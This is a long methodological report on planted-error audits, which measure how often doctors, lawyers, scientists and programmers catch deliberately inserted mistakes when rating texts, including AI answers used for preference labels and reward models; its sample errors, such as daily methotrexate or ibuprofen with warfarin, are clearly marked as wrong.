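# Planted-error audits of expert raters in medicine, law and science

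## What a planted-error audit is

A planted-error audit measures how well raters find mistakes in the texts they check. The auditor plants mistakes in some of a set of texts, gives the whole set to the people who normally rate such texts, and counts how many of the planted mistakes they catch.

Suppose a doctor rates ten answers that an AI system has written to patients' questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Before she sees them, an auditor changes a dose in three of them. In one, the auditor changes 15 milligrams of methotrexate once a week, an ordinary dose for rheumatoid arthritis, to 15 milligrams once a day, which can kill. The doctor marks down two of the altered answers and gives the third a 5. Her detection rate, the share of planted errors she caught, is two out of three.

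Three errors are far too few to judge one doctor by. A rater who catches half of such errors in the long run would catch all three in one audit out of eight, and none in another one out of eight. An audit with three hundred errors works the same way, and the method also applies to any profession whose members vouch for texts, such as scientists who review papers or lawyers who check briefs for fabricated citations.

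### Why agreement among experts is not enough

Giving the ten answers to a second doctor and seeing whether the two agree would be easier, and people usually do this when no outside answer exists. In *DECODE* (2026), a study in which experts interpret the internal features of AI models, consensus among experts "serves as a proxy for reliability" because nobody can check a single expert's judgment from outside. *Position* (2026), an essay on where datasets get their correct answers, describes neurologists who spent hours painting areas onto images of brain slices so that developers of brain-mapping software would have a reference to test their results against. The essay points out that such readings contain errors and inconsistencies, but no better map exists to compare them with.

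Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. If the second doctor also misses the daily methotrexate, the two agree perfectly on a lethal answer. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report a real case of shared error in *EduPanel*. They asked twelve people with teaching experience to rate educational videos, including one on cell division that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The study did not require a background in biology, and one rater admitted not knowing enough to judge the point, so the case is not evidence about biologists. It does show that unanimous agreement is weak evidence of correctness when raters share a blind spot.

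Raw agreement overstates reliability, especially when raters seldom find errors. Two doctors who each approve nine of ten answers, and each mark down a different one, agree on eight of the ten without ever finding the same error. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical AI text, found moderate to high raw agreement among labellers on whether a passage contained an error, but a low alpha, partly because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. Alpha was also low among the medical experts who adjudicated the passages, so the paper treats their verdicts as one more view of the data. The main problem would remain even if alpha were high, because correcting for chance does not address errors that both experts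 miss for the same reason.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the same difficulty in OpenAI's own training data. When a second rater checked answers that one paid rater had called "flawless", without help, only 6% got a seriously lower rating. The researchers then had an AI model write criticisms of "flawless" answers, and where the model claimed a problem, they asked people to review the answer again using the criticism. In 24% of cases these reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the model had flagged, and a confident criticism may also lead a reviewer to report a problem without good reason. Still, some of those answers had serious flaws that a second unaided rater would probably have missed.

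An auditor who plants an error knows where it is without needing a second opinion, provided the alteration really is an error. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark built by having AI models insert errors into scientific papers, human annotators accepted 53 of 59 insertions by one model and 57 of 59 by another as valid scientific errors. Without this check, an auditor would have blamed raters for missing a few alterations that were not errors.

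### The parts of an audit

Every audit starts from a source text, which is the text before the auditor changes it. In the example, this is the AI system's original answer with the weekly dose. The planted error is the change the auditor makes, together with a note of where the change is and why it is wrong.

McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. In one case, the code created a list of separate empty lists, and a programmer replaced it with a shorter line that repeats a single empty list several times. The two versions look alike when printed, but in the second, changing one of the lists changes all the others. After each edit, the programmer wrote an explanation of the bug, worded as if she had found it while reviewing a colleague's code. This explanation serves as the answer key, which another person can compare with a review to decide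 whether the reviewer found this bug or raised a different issue.

The seven unaltered answers in the doctor's set are clean controls. They let the auditor count false alarms, which are correct passages that a rater marks as wrong. Without them, a doctor could give every answer a 1 and get a perfect detection rate with no false alarms. Someone first has to check the controls for natural errors, which are mistakes the AI system made unprompted. If a control contained a wrong dose, a doctor who marked it down would be right, but the audit would count it against her. The mix of altered and unaltered answers also sets the error prevalence, the share of texts in the set that contain an error. Here it is three in ten if the controls are clean.

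The rater is the person being tested, and the response is what she gives back, such as a number, a comment, a choice between two answers or a recommendation to reject. The rater's score comes from a rule that classifies each response as "caught" or "missed". The rule needs a threshold, which is partly a matter of choice. Dong and colleagues showed raters an AI judge's scores, after replacing some with wrong ones, and asked how much they agreed with each score on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 or a 2 as a catch. By that rule, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. If a 3 had also counted as a catch, each figure would have stayed the same or risen.

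In that study, the mistake was in the machine's assessment, and the video was unaltered. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a similar audit for translation. Its raters received translations on which earlier reviewers had already marked errors, and the researchers added some marks where there was no error. On average, the raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in. A group average would have hidden those raters, whom an employer would most want to know about.

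### Preference labels

An error that a rater missed used to harm mainly the people who relied on the text. Developers now also use ratings to train AI systems, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These ratings are preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater judged better. The model writes several answers to the same question and raters rank them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters never see most of the answers that their labels influence. McAleese and colleagues followed these steps to train their AI critic.

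The doctor might next compare two answers about methotrexate. One gives the correct weekly dose in a curt paragraph, while the other is warm and well organised but gives the dose as daily. If she prefers the second, she labels the lethal answer as the better one. A single label of this kind does little damage, but training rewards whatever raters consistently favour, and McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent biases in labels may degrade the result.

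Developers also use expert ratings for evaluation. *Thomson* (2026), an account of how one group trains language models, describes expert annotations as the "gold labels" that developers use to validate LLM judges, which are AI models that grade other models' output. If the expert overlooks the dose, a judge that also overlooks it will appear accurate.

One reason to pay professionals to rate answers is that untrained raters go by how an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, trusted assertive answers more and spotted fewer factual errors in them. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that fluent prose has the same effect. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the weakness is in the readers, and more polished answers are unlikely to reduce it.

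Generally competent raters can also lack the knowledge that a task requires. The programmers who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about fifty minutes on each review, but some still didn't know enough about, for instance, a particular software library. *Thomson* calls clinicians, financial analysts and lawyers an expensive, low-throughput resource, and offers a procedure for getting them to agree more without paying for more of their time. Better agreement may well be worth having, but the developer pays specialists expecting them to catch what others miss, and an audit can measure how often they do.

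### Noticing, naming and marking down

"Catching" an error can mean that a rater notices it, names it, or lowers the rating because of it. Each can happen without the others, as the methotrexate answer shows.

The doctor may pause at the word "daily," assume the patient is on an unusual regimen, and give the answer a 5. Nothing in her response then shows that she noticed the error. Or she may type "shouldn't this be weekly?" in the comment box and still give a 5, because the answer is clear and she was asked to rate how helpful it was.

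A rater can also give a low rating without noticing the planted error. She might give an answer a 2 because it is long-winded and never see the wrong dose. An auditor who counts low ratings will still credit her with catching it. Her comments can also seem to identify the error if she pastes "check all doses against the formulary" under every answer she reads.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers medical papers with planted errors of method, including a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers named that flaw, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject them. So up to 40% of the rejecting reviewers turned a paper down without naming its biased assignment, although each paper had eight other major planted errors that could have led them to reject it. Reviewers who named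 the flaw without rejecting the paper may have wanted it revised.

The study by Dong and colleagues separates the responses more cleanly. The raters first scored each video alone, then saw the AI judge's scores and could revise their own. They agreed much less with the planted scores than with the correct ones (2.73 against 3.85 on average), but they rarely changed their own ratings in either case (21% of the time for planted scores and 17% for correct ones). Dong and colleagues conclude that "detection does not imply revision". The low revision rate is not a sign of carelessness, because a rater who sees that the AI's score is wrong has good reason to keep her own. An auditor who looked only at changed ratings would therefore have missed most of what the raters noticed.

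Which of the three to count depends on how the rater's response will be used. A journal editor can act on a named error even if the reviewer liked the paper. With preference labels, usually only the choice reaches the reward model, so a comment naming the error has no effect unless someone uses it in training. An audit of preference labels should therefore count first whether raters marked the item down, and then use whether they named the error to check that they did so for the right reason.

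### Where the method comes from

Software engineers planted errors before the other groups in this report did. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known faults to a program before testing it, then using the share that testers found to estimate how many unknown faults remained. The practice became known as error seeding, fault seeding or "bebugging". *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a US National Bureau of Standards guide by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, lists it among the methods of analysing test data. Some advocates also thought it would motivate programmers, who would search harder if they knew that someone else had put errors in their programs. This effect is a problem for an audit of raters, which is meant to measure their ordinary level of care.

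Medical journals began doing the same with manuscripts in the 1990s. Smith (1997), then editor of the *BMJ*, recalled in *Peer review*, an editorial in the journal, that ten years earlier there had been almost no evidence on whether reviewing worked. Editors could grade their own reviewers, but those grades were also opinions and had the same problem of inconsistency as the reviews. Callaham and Waeckerle collected 33 editors' ratings of 2,220 reviews and, in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), called the ratings "only modestly consistent".

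Godlee, Gale and Martyn presented a more direct test at the same congress. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two of the eight weaknesses.

### Two questions for the evidence

A buyer of expert labels first needs to know whether experts catch more errors than laypeople. Many comparisons cannot settle this because they treat the expert's answer as the truth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, for example, measured crowdworkers against expert annotations, so it could not detect errors that the experts missed. A planted-error audit scores both groups against the same answer key. The gap between the groups may also vary by type of error. A doctor would probably be much better than a layperson at spotting a wrong dose, but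 little or no better at spotting a contradiction between statements two lines apart.

The other question is whether planted errors represent the natural ones that developers and editors worry about. Software testers have long known that their method depends on this. According to the teaching notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, the share of seeded faults that testers find is a guide to their work as a whole only if the seeded faults are representative of actual ones.

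Planted errors may not be representative of natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found their planted bugs harder to spot, and on average more severe, than the bugs that raters had reported in ordinary work. Part of that difference arises because the comparison group contained only bugs that somebody had already caught. Neither group included the natural errors that everyone overlooks, which matter most here.

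Researchers can study natural errors instead of planted ones, but establishing what the errors are takes far more work. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists searched AI-written solutions for the first step with a genuine error, including solutions that reached the correct final answer by a faulty route. They labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. The researchers then combined these labels with the outcome of a debate among AI models, and adjudicated between the two sources without knowing which was which. The resulting answer key still depends partly on the physicists' ability to find errors, which is what an audit is meant to measure.

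## Writing the errors and inserting them

Auditors do most of their work before any rater sees a text. They first choose source texts, remove any errors already in them, and decide which types of error to plant. They then write the errors, have independent experts confirm that each one is wrong and matters, remove any signs of editing, and record where each error is and why it is wrong.

### Choosing and clearing the source texts

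The source texts should be the kind that raters normally see, and the raters should not be able to find the originals. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers to test AI systems that review research. They chose papers posted after the training cutoff of every model they used, so that no model could have memorised the correct version. Human raters with a search engine could similarly look up a published paper and compare it with the altered version.

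Clearing a text means searching it for existing errors. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) built most of *MEDEC*, a collection of clinical texts with planted errors, from medical exam questions. Their annotators first checked each question and its answer, and dropped any that contained mistakes or ambiguous information. Dropping a doubtful text usually takes less work than resolving the doubt.

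Long texts are much harder to clear of existing errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not assess the flaws the papers already had, so he could not say how many of the AI reviewers' other comments were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues tried to judge such comments with panels of AI models. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on whether a review had found a known planted error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was justified. In practice, a "clean" text is one in which competent people have searched and found nothing, so it should be short enough for them to search properly.

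### Types of error and what catching them takes

The most useful way to classify errors is by what a rater needs to catch them. By reading carefully, any rater can catch a contradiction or a step that does not follow from the one before. Other errors take professional knowledge to catch, and even a specialist would miss some of them without looking something up.

| Error type | Example | What catching it takes |
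|---|---|---|
| Algebra slip | A derivation expands (x − 3)² as x² − 6x − 9 | Attention |
| Invalid inference | Everyone with the disease has a fever, this patient has a fever, so she has the disease | Attention |
| Wrong dose | An answer gives an adult's daily maximum of paracetamol as 8 grams instead of 4 | Professional knowledge |
| Missed contraindication | An answer suggests propranolol against migraine to a patient who has mentioned her asthma | Professional knowledge |
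| Unsuitable statistical test | A study measures the same patients before and after treatment, then uses a test meant for two separate groups | Professional knowledge |
| Omission | A psychology paper lacks the statement that it reports all measures and exclusions | Professional knowledge of what should be there |
| Nonexistent case | A brief cites *Halvorsen v. Tri-County Freight*, a name invented for this example | Looking it up |
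| Real case cited for something it does not say | A brief cites *Gideon v. Wainwright* for a tenant's right to a free lawyer, but the case concerns criminal defendants | Looking it up, unless the rater knows the case |

As the last row suggests, the answer depends partly on the rater. Most American lawyers know *Gideon* but would have to look up an obscure appeal. (The section on lawyers covers a Princeton dataset of legal citations.) Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI reviewers. In one astrophysics paper, they changed a figure quoted from earlier work from 14.3% to 16.5%, an error nobody could spot from the sentence alone. The one system that always fetched the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better, fetching the papers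 gave no advantage.

An auditor should decide what the intended raters will need to find the errors, and whether the audit gives them enough time and access to get it. If raters cannot search a legal database, an audit with invented cases measures how suspicious they are and is a poor test of how well they check citations.

An omission leaves no wrong sentence to point at. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the AI models, and he made it harder largely by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Seven of the final 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions. But a missing sentence is an error only if the text needed it, and Litvak admits that he did not check all 100 by hand, so a few of the seven may be omissions that a reasonable reviewer would forgive.

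### How many errors, how serious and how well hidden

If each text contains only one error, the auditor knows what a low rating probably refers to. *MEDEC* uses one error per text, which *MEDIC* (2024), a set of tests for medical AI, calls a limitation. Planting several errors per text yields more data for each hour of an expensive rater's time, and Litvak planted ten in each paper. But the errors then no longer test the rater independently, because a doctor who finds one may search harder for others, or decide the answer is bad and stop reading.

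Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper and kept a fourth unaltered. Each altered copy normally contained four errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general argument. An AI system can review each copy without remembering the others. A human would soon notice the differences, so an auditor of human raters should show each person only one version of a text and rotate the versions among the raters.

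Severity is how much harm an error does, and subtlety is how hard it is to see. Changing "weekly" to "daily" in a methotrexate answer alters a single word and can kill. Zubeldia and colleagues used a single scale from "subtle" to "blatant", which mixes the two. Its subtle end includes "affect" written for "effect", which harms nobody, but also a changed sign in a formula for the brightness of a galaxy:

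I_b · exp[−b(R/R_e)^(1/m) + b(R_b/R_e)^(1/m)]

Here I_b is the brightness at distance R_b from the centre. When R equals R_b, the two terms in the exponent cancel and the formula correctly gives I_b. Zubeldia and colleagues changed the plus to a minus, so the terms add up and the formula gives too low a value. A reader who tries R = R_b will find the error within a minute, but skimming will probably not reveal it.

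Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant. An auditor can therefore change the overall detection rate just by changing the mix of subtle and blatant errors, so auditors should record severity and subtlety separately and report results for each level. *MedErrBench* (2026), another collection of medical errors, labels each item with a difficulty level and a type of reasoning, which makes such a breakdown possible.

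### Who writes the errors

People with the right training can write errors that fit the text closely, but they are slow. For part of *MEDEC*, four medical students altered 244 real hospital notes, replacing a medical term with a similar but distinct one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing. The contradictions make each error easy to prove, but they also give the rater at least two clues that a natural error might not provide.

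Creating errors by fixed rules takes less work and leaves less to dispute. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) concerns an AI system that writes answers from a supplied list of arguments. The system rarely made mistakes, so the researchers changed the list and left the answer alone. Removing an argument from the list left the answer with an unsourced point, and adding one made the answer incomplete. This produced 667 faulty examples from 312 sound ones. The method works only when a rater's task is to compare a text with its source.

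A language model can write errors of almost any type in large numbers. *FLAWS* had a model write errors that undermined a key claim of each paper, because errors from a fixed list may have little to do with a paper's argument. The model could alter several passages to plant one error and keep the paper consistent. It then returned the original text, the altered text and an explanation, which is most of what an auditor needs to record.

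An auditor can also reuse a real error. If a model once told a patient to take a drug twice as often as is safe, the auditor can insert that advice into an error-free answer to the same question. The planted error is then one that a model has actually made. However, auditors can't reuse real errors that everyone misses, because someone has to catch an error before it can be reused.

### Confirming that each error is an error

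Errors written by a model especially need checking. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), a radiologist and a trainee examined reports in which GPT-4 was supposed to insert one specific error each. The intended error was present in 95% of the reports meant to swap left and right, but in only 63% of those meant to contain a negation error, such as "no fracture" for "fracture". One kind of error about change since an earlier scan was present in 8 of the 14 reports meant to contain it.

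*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, reports a similar check on a sample of 40 errors planted in scientific papers. The researchers judged 33 valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. A perfect reviewer who flagged only the 33 valid errors would have a detection rate of 82.5% when scored against all 40. Checking a sample gives a rough estimate of how many planted errors are invalid or ambiguous. An audit with a few dozen errors can check them all, and should if anyone's job depends on the result.

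The errors should be confirmed by experts who neither wrote them nor serve as raters. An expert who is asked "this is the planted error, do you agree?" may simply agree. It is better to show the original and altered versions in random order, ask which is correct, and then ask what would happen to someone who relied on the wrong one. If the experts still disagree after consulting a reference, the auditor should drop the error.

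### Removing tell-tale signs

A rater may catch a planted error because the edit is noticeable. The new sentence may use American spelling in a British text, or the conclusion of a report may no longer match its findings. *ReXErr* (2024), a method for planting errors in radiology reports with a language model, has trouble keeping the two consistent. Its developers had a clinician compare 100 altered reports with their originals, looking for obvious changes and for wording that radiologists would not use.

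Software can catch some faulty edits before a person reviews them. Zubeldia and colleagues rejected an edit if the passage to be replaced occurred more than once, if the edit added or removed a reference, or if the altered paper no longer compiled.

In a blind test, the reader does not know which texts are altered. For *Wronging a Right* (2018), a study of artificial grammar mistakes, one person tried to pick out 50 artificial sentences mixed with 50 real ones. With one method of generating the mistakes, 13 of the person's 16 picks were right, so a few sentences were plainly artificial. With another, only 7 of 14 picks were right, which is no better than guessing.

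The auditor can also edit the clean controls, so that raters can't use signs of editing to spot errors. For the exam-based part of *MEDEC*, annotators inserted a wrong answer into the patient's story to make the faulty text and the right answer to make the correct text, so either version could contain an awkward join.

### How OpenAI made its bugs in 2024

McAleese and colleagues combined several of these steps in a procedure they called tampering, which they used to produce faulty code for training CriticGPT, OpenAI's AI critic. A contractor received a programming question with ChatGPT's answer, edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, and then explained the bug in writing as if she had caught it in code review.

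Next, the contractor ran an AI critic on the altered code. If it found the bug, she was told to try a trickier one. She was supposed to submit a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three samples, although McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this. They updated the critic twice during the work. The contractor then ranked critiques of the altered code, which was easier because she knew what they should have found. OpenAI's short public account, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), notes that the method covered errors that a reviewer could point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer.

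To test whether the tampering was detectable, the researchers trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, and larger ones did better. The small classifiers' poor results are reassuring, because an obvious trace, such as an odd way of formatting edited lines, should be easy even for them to learn. The larger ones may have recognised the bugs themselves, so their success is harder to interpret. An auditor who runs such a test should therefore try a simple classifier first.

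Requiring that a critic miss each bug made the bugs harder for both the critics and the research team. It also partly set the detection rate in advance. Suppose a critic finds each easy bug 90% of the time and each hard bug 30% of the time. If half the bugs in a batch are easy and half are hard, its detection rate on the whole batch is 60%.

Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of finding each easy bug and a 30% chance of finding each hard one. On a set with equal numbers of both, its detection rate is 60%. If only the bugs it misses at least once in three independent tries are kept, about 27% of the easy bugs (1 − 0.9³) and 97% of the hard bugs (1 − 0.3³) remain, and its detection rate on them is 43%. If only the bugs it misses all three times are kept, almost all of them are hard, and the rate is about 30%. The detection rate falls because the mix of bugs changes, while the critic's ability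 stays the same.

If human raters struggle with the same bugs as the critic, they will also score lower on the surviving bugs. A detection rate on selected errors therefore cannot show how often raters catch errors in general. It can still be used to compare groups who see the same errors, provided the selection did not favour one group. OpenAI's selection worked against its AI critics, and they still caught more of the inserted bugs than the human contractors did. An auditor who pilots errors on doctors and keeps only those the doctors missed has largely ensured that doctors will do badly. Selection may also be one reason OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder than the natural bugs that raters had caught, as a later section discusses.

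### A worked example

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks an AI system what she can take for a headache. The system answers:

> Paracetamol is usually the safest choice. You can take 500 mg to 1 g up to four times a day. If you need it for more than a few days, tell the clinic that monitors your warfarin. Do not take ibuprofen or aspirin unless a doctor who knows about your warfarin agrees, because both make serious bleeding more likely.

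Two pharmacists check the answer and find nothing wrong with it. The auditor then replaces the last sentence:

> Paracetamol is usually the safest choice. You can take 500 mg to 1 g up to four times a day. If you need it for more than a few days, tell the clinic that monitors your warfarin. If that is not enough, you can add ibuprofen, 400 mg up to three times a day, always with food to protect your stomach.

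The new sentence is about as long as the old one and just as helpful in tone. The ibuprofen dose is ordinary, so a rater who checks only the numbers will find nothing wrong. If the auditor had added the advice but kept the warning, the answer would have contradicted itself, and an attentive layperson could have caught the error. With the warning gone, the rater has to know that combining ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous to catch it.

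The auditor keeps this record, which the raters do not see:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Item 17, altered version |
| Place | Fourth and last sentence |
| Original text | "Do not take ibuprofen or aspirin unless…" (stored in full) |
| Altered text | "If that is not enough, you can add ibuprofen…" (stored in full) |
| Type | Missed contraindication |
| What catching it takes | Professional knowledge |
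| Severity | High: possible serious bleeding |
| Subtlety | Medium: the combination is well known, but the advice sounds careful |
| Explanation | "This patient takes warfarin. Adding ibuprofen raises her risk of serious bleeding, and food does not remove that risk." |
| Confirmation | Two other pharmacists, working separately, chose the original as correct and rated the error serious |
| Check for signs of editing | A colleague who saw ten answers could not tell which ones the auditor had edited |

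The explanation follows OpenAI's practice and reads like a reviewer's comment. The auditor should complete the record before the audit begins, because after reading the responses they may be tempted to count a vague remark about painkillers as finding the error.

### Consent, debriefing and keeping altered texts out of use

Raters should know that they may receive texts with deliberate errors, but telling them which texts or how many would spoil the test. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of how far doctors rely on ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. According to its 2025 registry entry, an ethics board approved the trial a month before it was due to start. The entry's main description disclosed that some recommendations would contain deliberate flaws, while a field marked as hidden gave the number, three cases out of six. A company that audits its own raters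 can put a similar general notice in their contracts, which should also specify whether the results can affect their pay.

Some studies deceive participants more actively. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, and they kept its first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it. Such deception makes debriefing essential. Even in a milder audit, the auditor should show each rater every planted error and its correction afterwards. Otherwise, a doctor who gave the warfarin answer a 5 may leave more confident that the combination is safe.

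The altered texts must also never reach anyone who might act on them. The patients in *Trust or Verify?* were fictitious, as NEJM Clinician notes, so the wrong advice could not harm real patients. When the source is a real patient's record, the auditor should work on a copy outside the clinical system. Ben Abacha and colleagues removed identifying details from their hospital notes and released the notes only to people who signed a data use agreement.

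If a rater prefers an answer altered to recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin, her preference label could help train a model to give the same advice. Each altered text and every label it receives should therefore carry an identifier, so that the developer can remove those labels before training.

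## Running the audit and scoring the raters

How an auditor runs an audit can change the detection rate a good deal, even when the errors stay the same. Radiologists at one hospital missed 30% of a set of cancers in their ordinary work, but when some of them later read the same images in a study, they missed 12%. The auditor therefore has to decide before the raters start what they will know, how long they will have, what they may look up and how many of the texts will contain an error.

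### What the raters know

Telling raters that a batch contains planted errors will usually raise the detection rate, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. It will probably raise false alarms too, since raters become suspicious of correct passages. Being watched can alone change performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets in pictures while being filmed.

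An announcement can also lower effort. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues told unpaid reviewers that the papers they would receive were part of a study. The researchers thought that the artificial task might have made reviewers less careful, or that the scrutiny might have made them more careful. Some reviewers searched the literature and found the published articles on which the papers were based. They either assumed that the papers must be good, or realised that someone had added errors and looked harder.

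An unannounced audit comes closest to measuring how carefully raters normally work, and they can still consent to it. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe obtained written consent from fourteen breast radiologists, then inserted 100 mammograms into their screening work over nine months. Fifty showed cancer and fifty did not, and all carried fictitious names. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only if she tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case as not belonging to the normal workload. An auditor of AI ratings can likewise insert altered answers, and should ask the raters afterwards whether they suspected anything.

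### Time and access to references

More time should raise the detection rate, especially for errors that take careful reading or a search, but only if raters use it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly in a search for rare targets did not help them find more. A rater who is paid per answer has little reason to use an extra ten minutes. The auditor should keep the deadline and pay the same as in ordinary work, and record how long each rater spends.

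Access to references mainly helps raters detect errors that require looking something up. Giving raters a formulary or a legal database instead of the open web lets them check facts without finding the original text.

An audit may underrate raters if it omits the warnings they normally see on screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw two warning cues: the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation, produced by other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers more than error detection, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two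 cues.

### Clean controls and rare errors

Adding clean controls to a set makes errors rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. People missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

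Rarer kinds of target are also missed more often. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. An audit that plants a wrong dose in every fifth answer may therefore be a poor measure of how well raters catch an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

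The mammogram audit tested whether professionals show the effect. The inserted cases raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory, where half were cancers. The miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. The fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

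The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not have run the high-prevalence half there, because radiologists would have noticed that half their screening patients had cancer. The result fits the laboratory experiments well, but low prevalence may not explain all of the gap.

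When targets are rare, observers seem to demand more evidence before they call something a target, and to stop searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier studies consistently attribute most of the change to the demand for more evidence. Observers' ability to tell targets from other objects stays much the same, so false alarms usually fall as misses rise.

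Whether this happens to people who rate AI answers depends partly on what they learn about the error rate. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that when targets were rare in simple perceptual tasks, observers became more reluctant to call an item a target if they received feedback and more willing if they didn't. Caruso and colleagues describe a later experiment on identifying cancerous blood cells, in which rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to call a cell cancerous only when they received feedback.

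But Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed a similar blood-cell task in which students received no feedback during the main test and still missed more cancerous cells when these were rare. The researchers had told the students the share of cancerous cells before each block. The effect probably occurs because people come to expect few targets, whether from feedback or from an announcement. All of these experiments used images, and the effect may be weaker or stronger when people read prose.

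An auditor should match the error prevalence of ordinary work where possible. At a prevalence of 2%, an audit with 60 planted errors needs 3,000 texts. The auditor can avoid most of the extra reading by adding the altered texts slowly to the raters' normal workload, because the raters would have read the other texts anyway. If the auditor has to use a set in which half the texts contain errors, the detection rate is probably higher than it would be at work.

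### Withholding feedback until the end

Planted cases can change how people treat the other cases. Airports in many countries use a system that projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of bags and tells the screener at once when she has spotted one. Becker and colleagues tested the principle on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. Every student also got 50 extra trials with feedback. For about half the students, these trials were scattered among the ordinary ones and all contained a T. The other students got them in one block, and only half of the trials contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, with hardly any false alarms.

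Later experiments in the same paper indicated that the gain came from making targets seem more common and was largest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the extra trials. An audit that plants mostly wrong doses might therefore make doctors better at finding wrong doses while it lasts, but do little to help them find missed contraindications.

The gain can also come with more false alarms. On a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% among the images they wanted labelled. They mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. When they raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, the 290 participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the images to be labelled but raised more false alarms. This may be a good way to run a labelling operation, but in an audit of ordinary performance,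 the auditor should withhold feedback until every rater has finished.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

One altered answer tells a patient on warfarin to add ibuprofen. One doctor comments, "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding." Another writes, "The last sentence worries me," and a third, "Be more careful with painkillers." The first doctor has named the error. The second has located it without saying what is wrong, and the third might be referring to the paracetamol that the answer also mentions.

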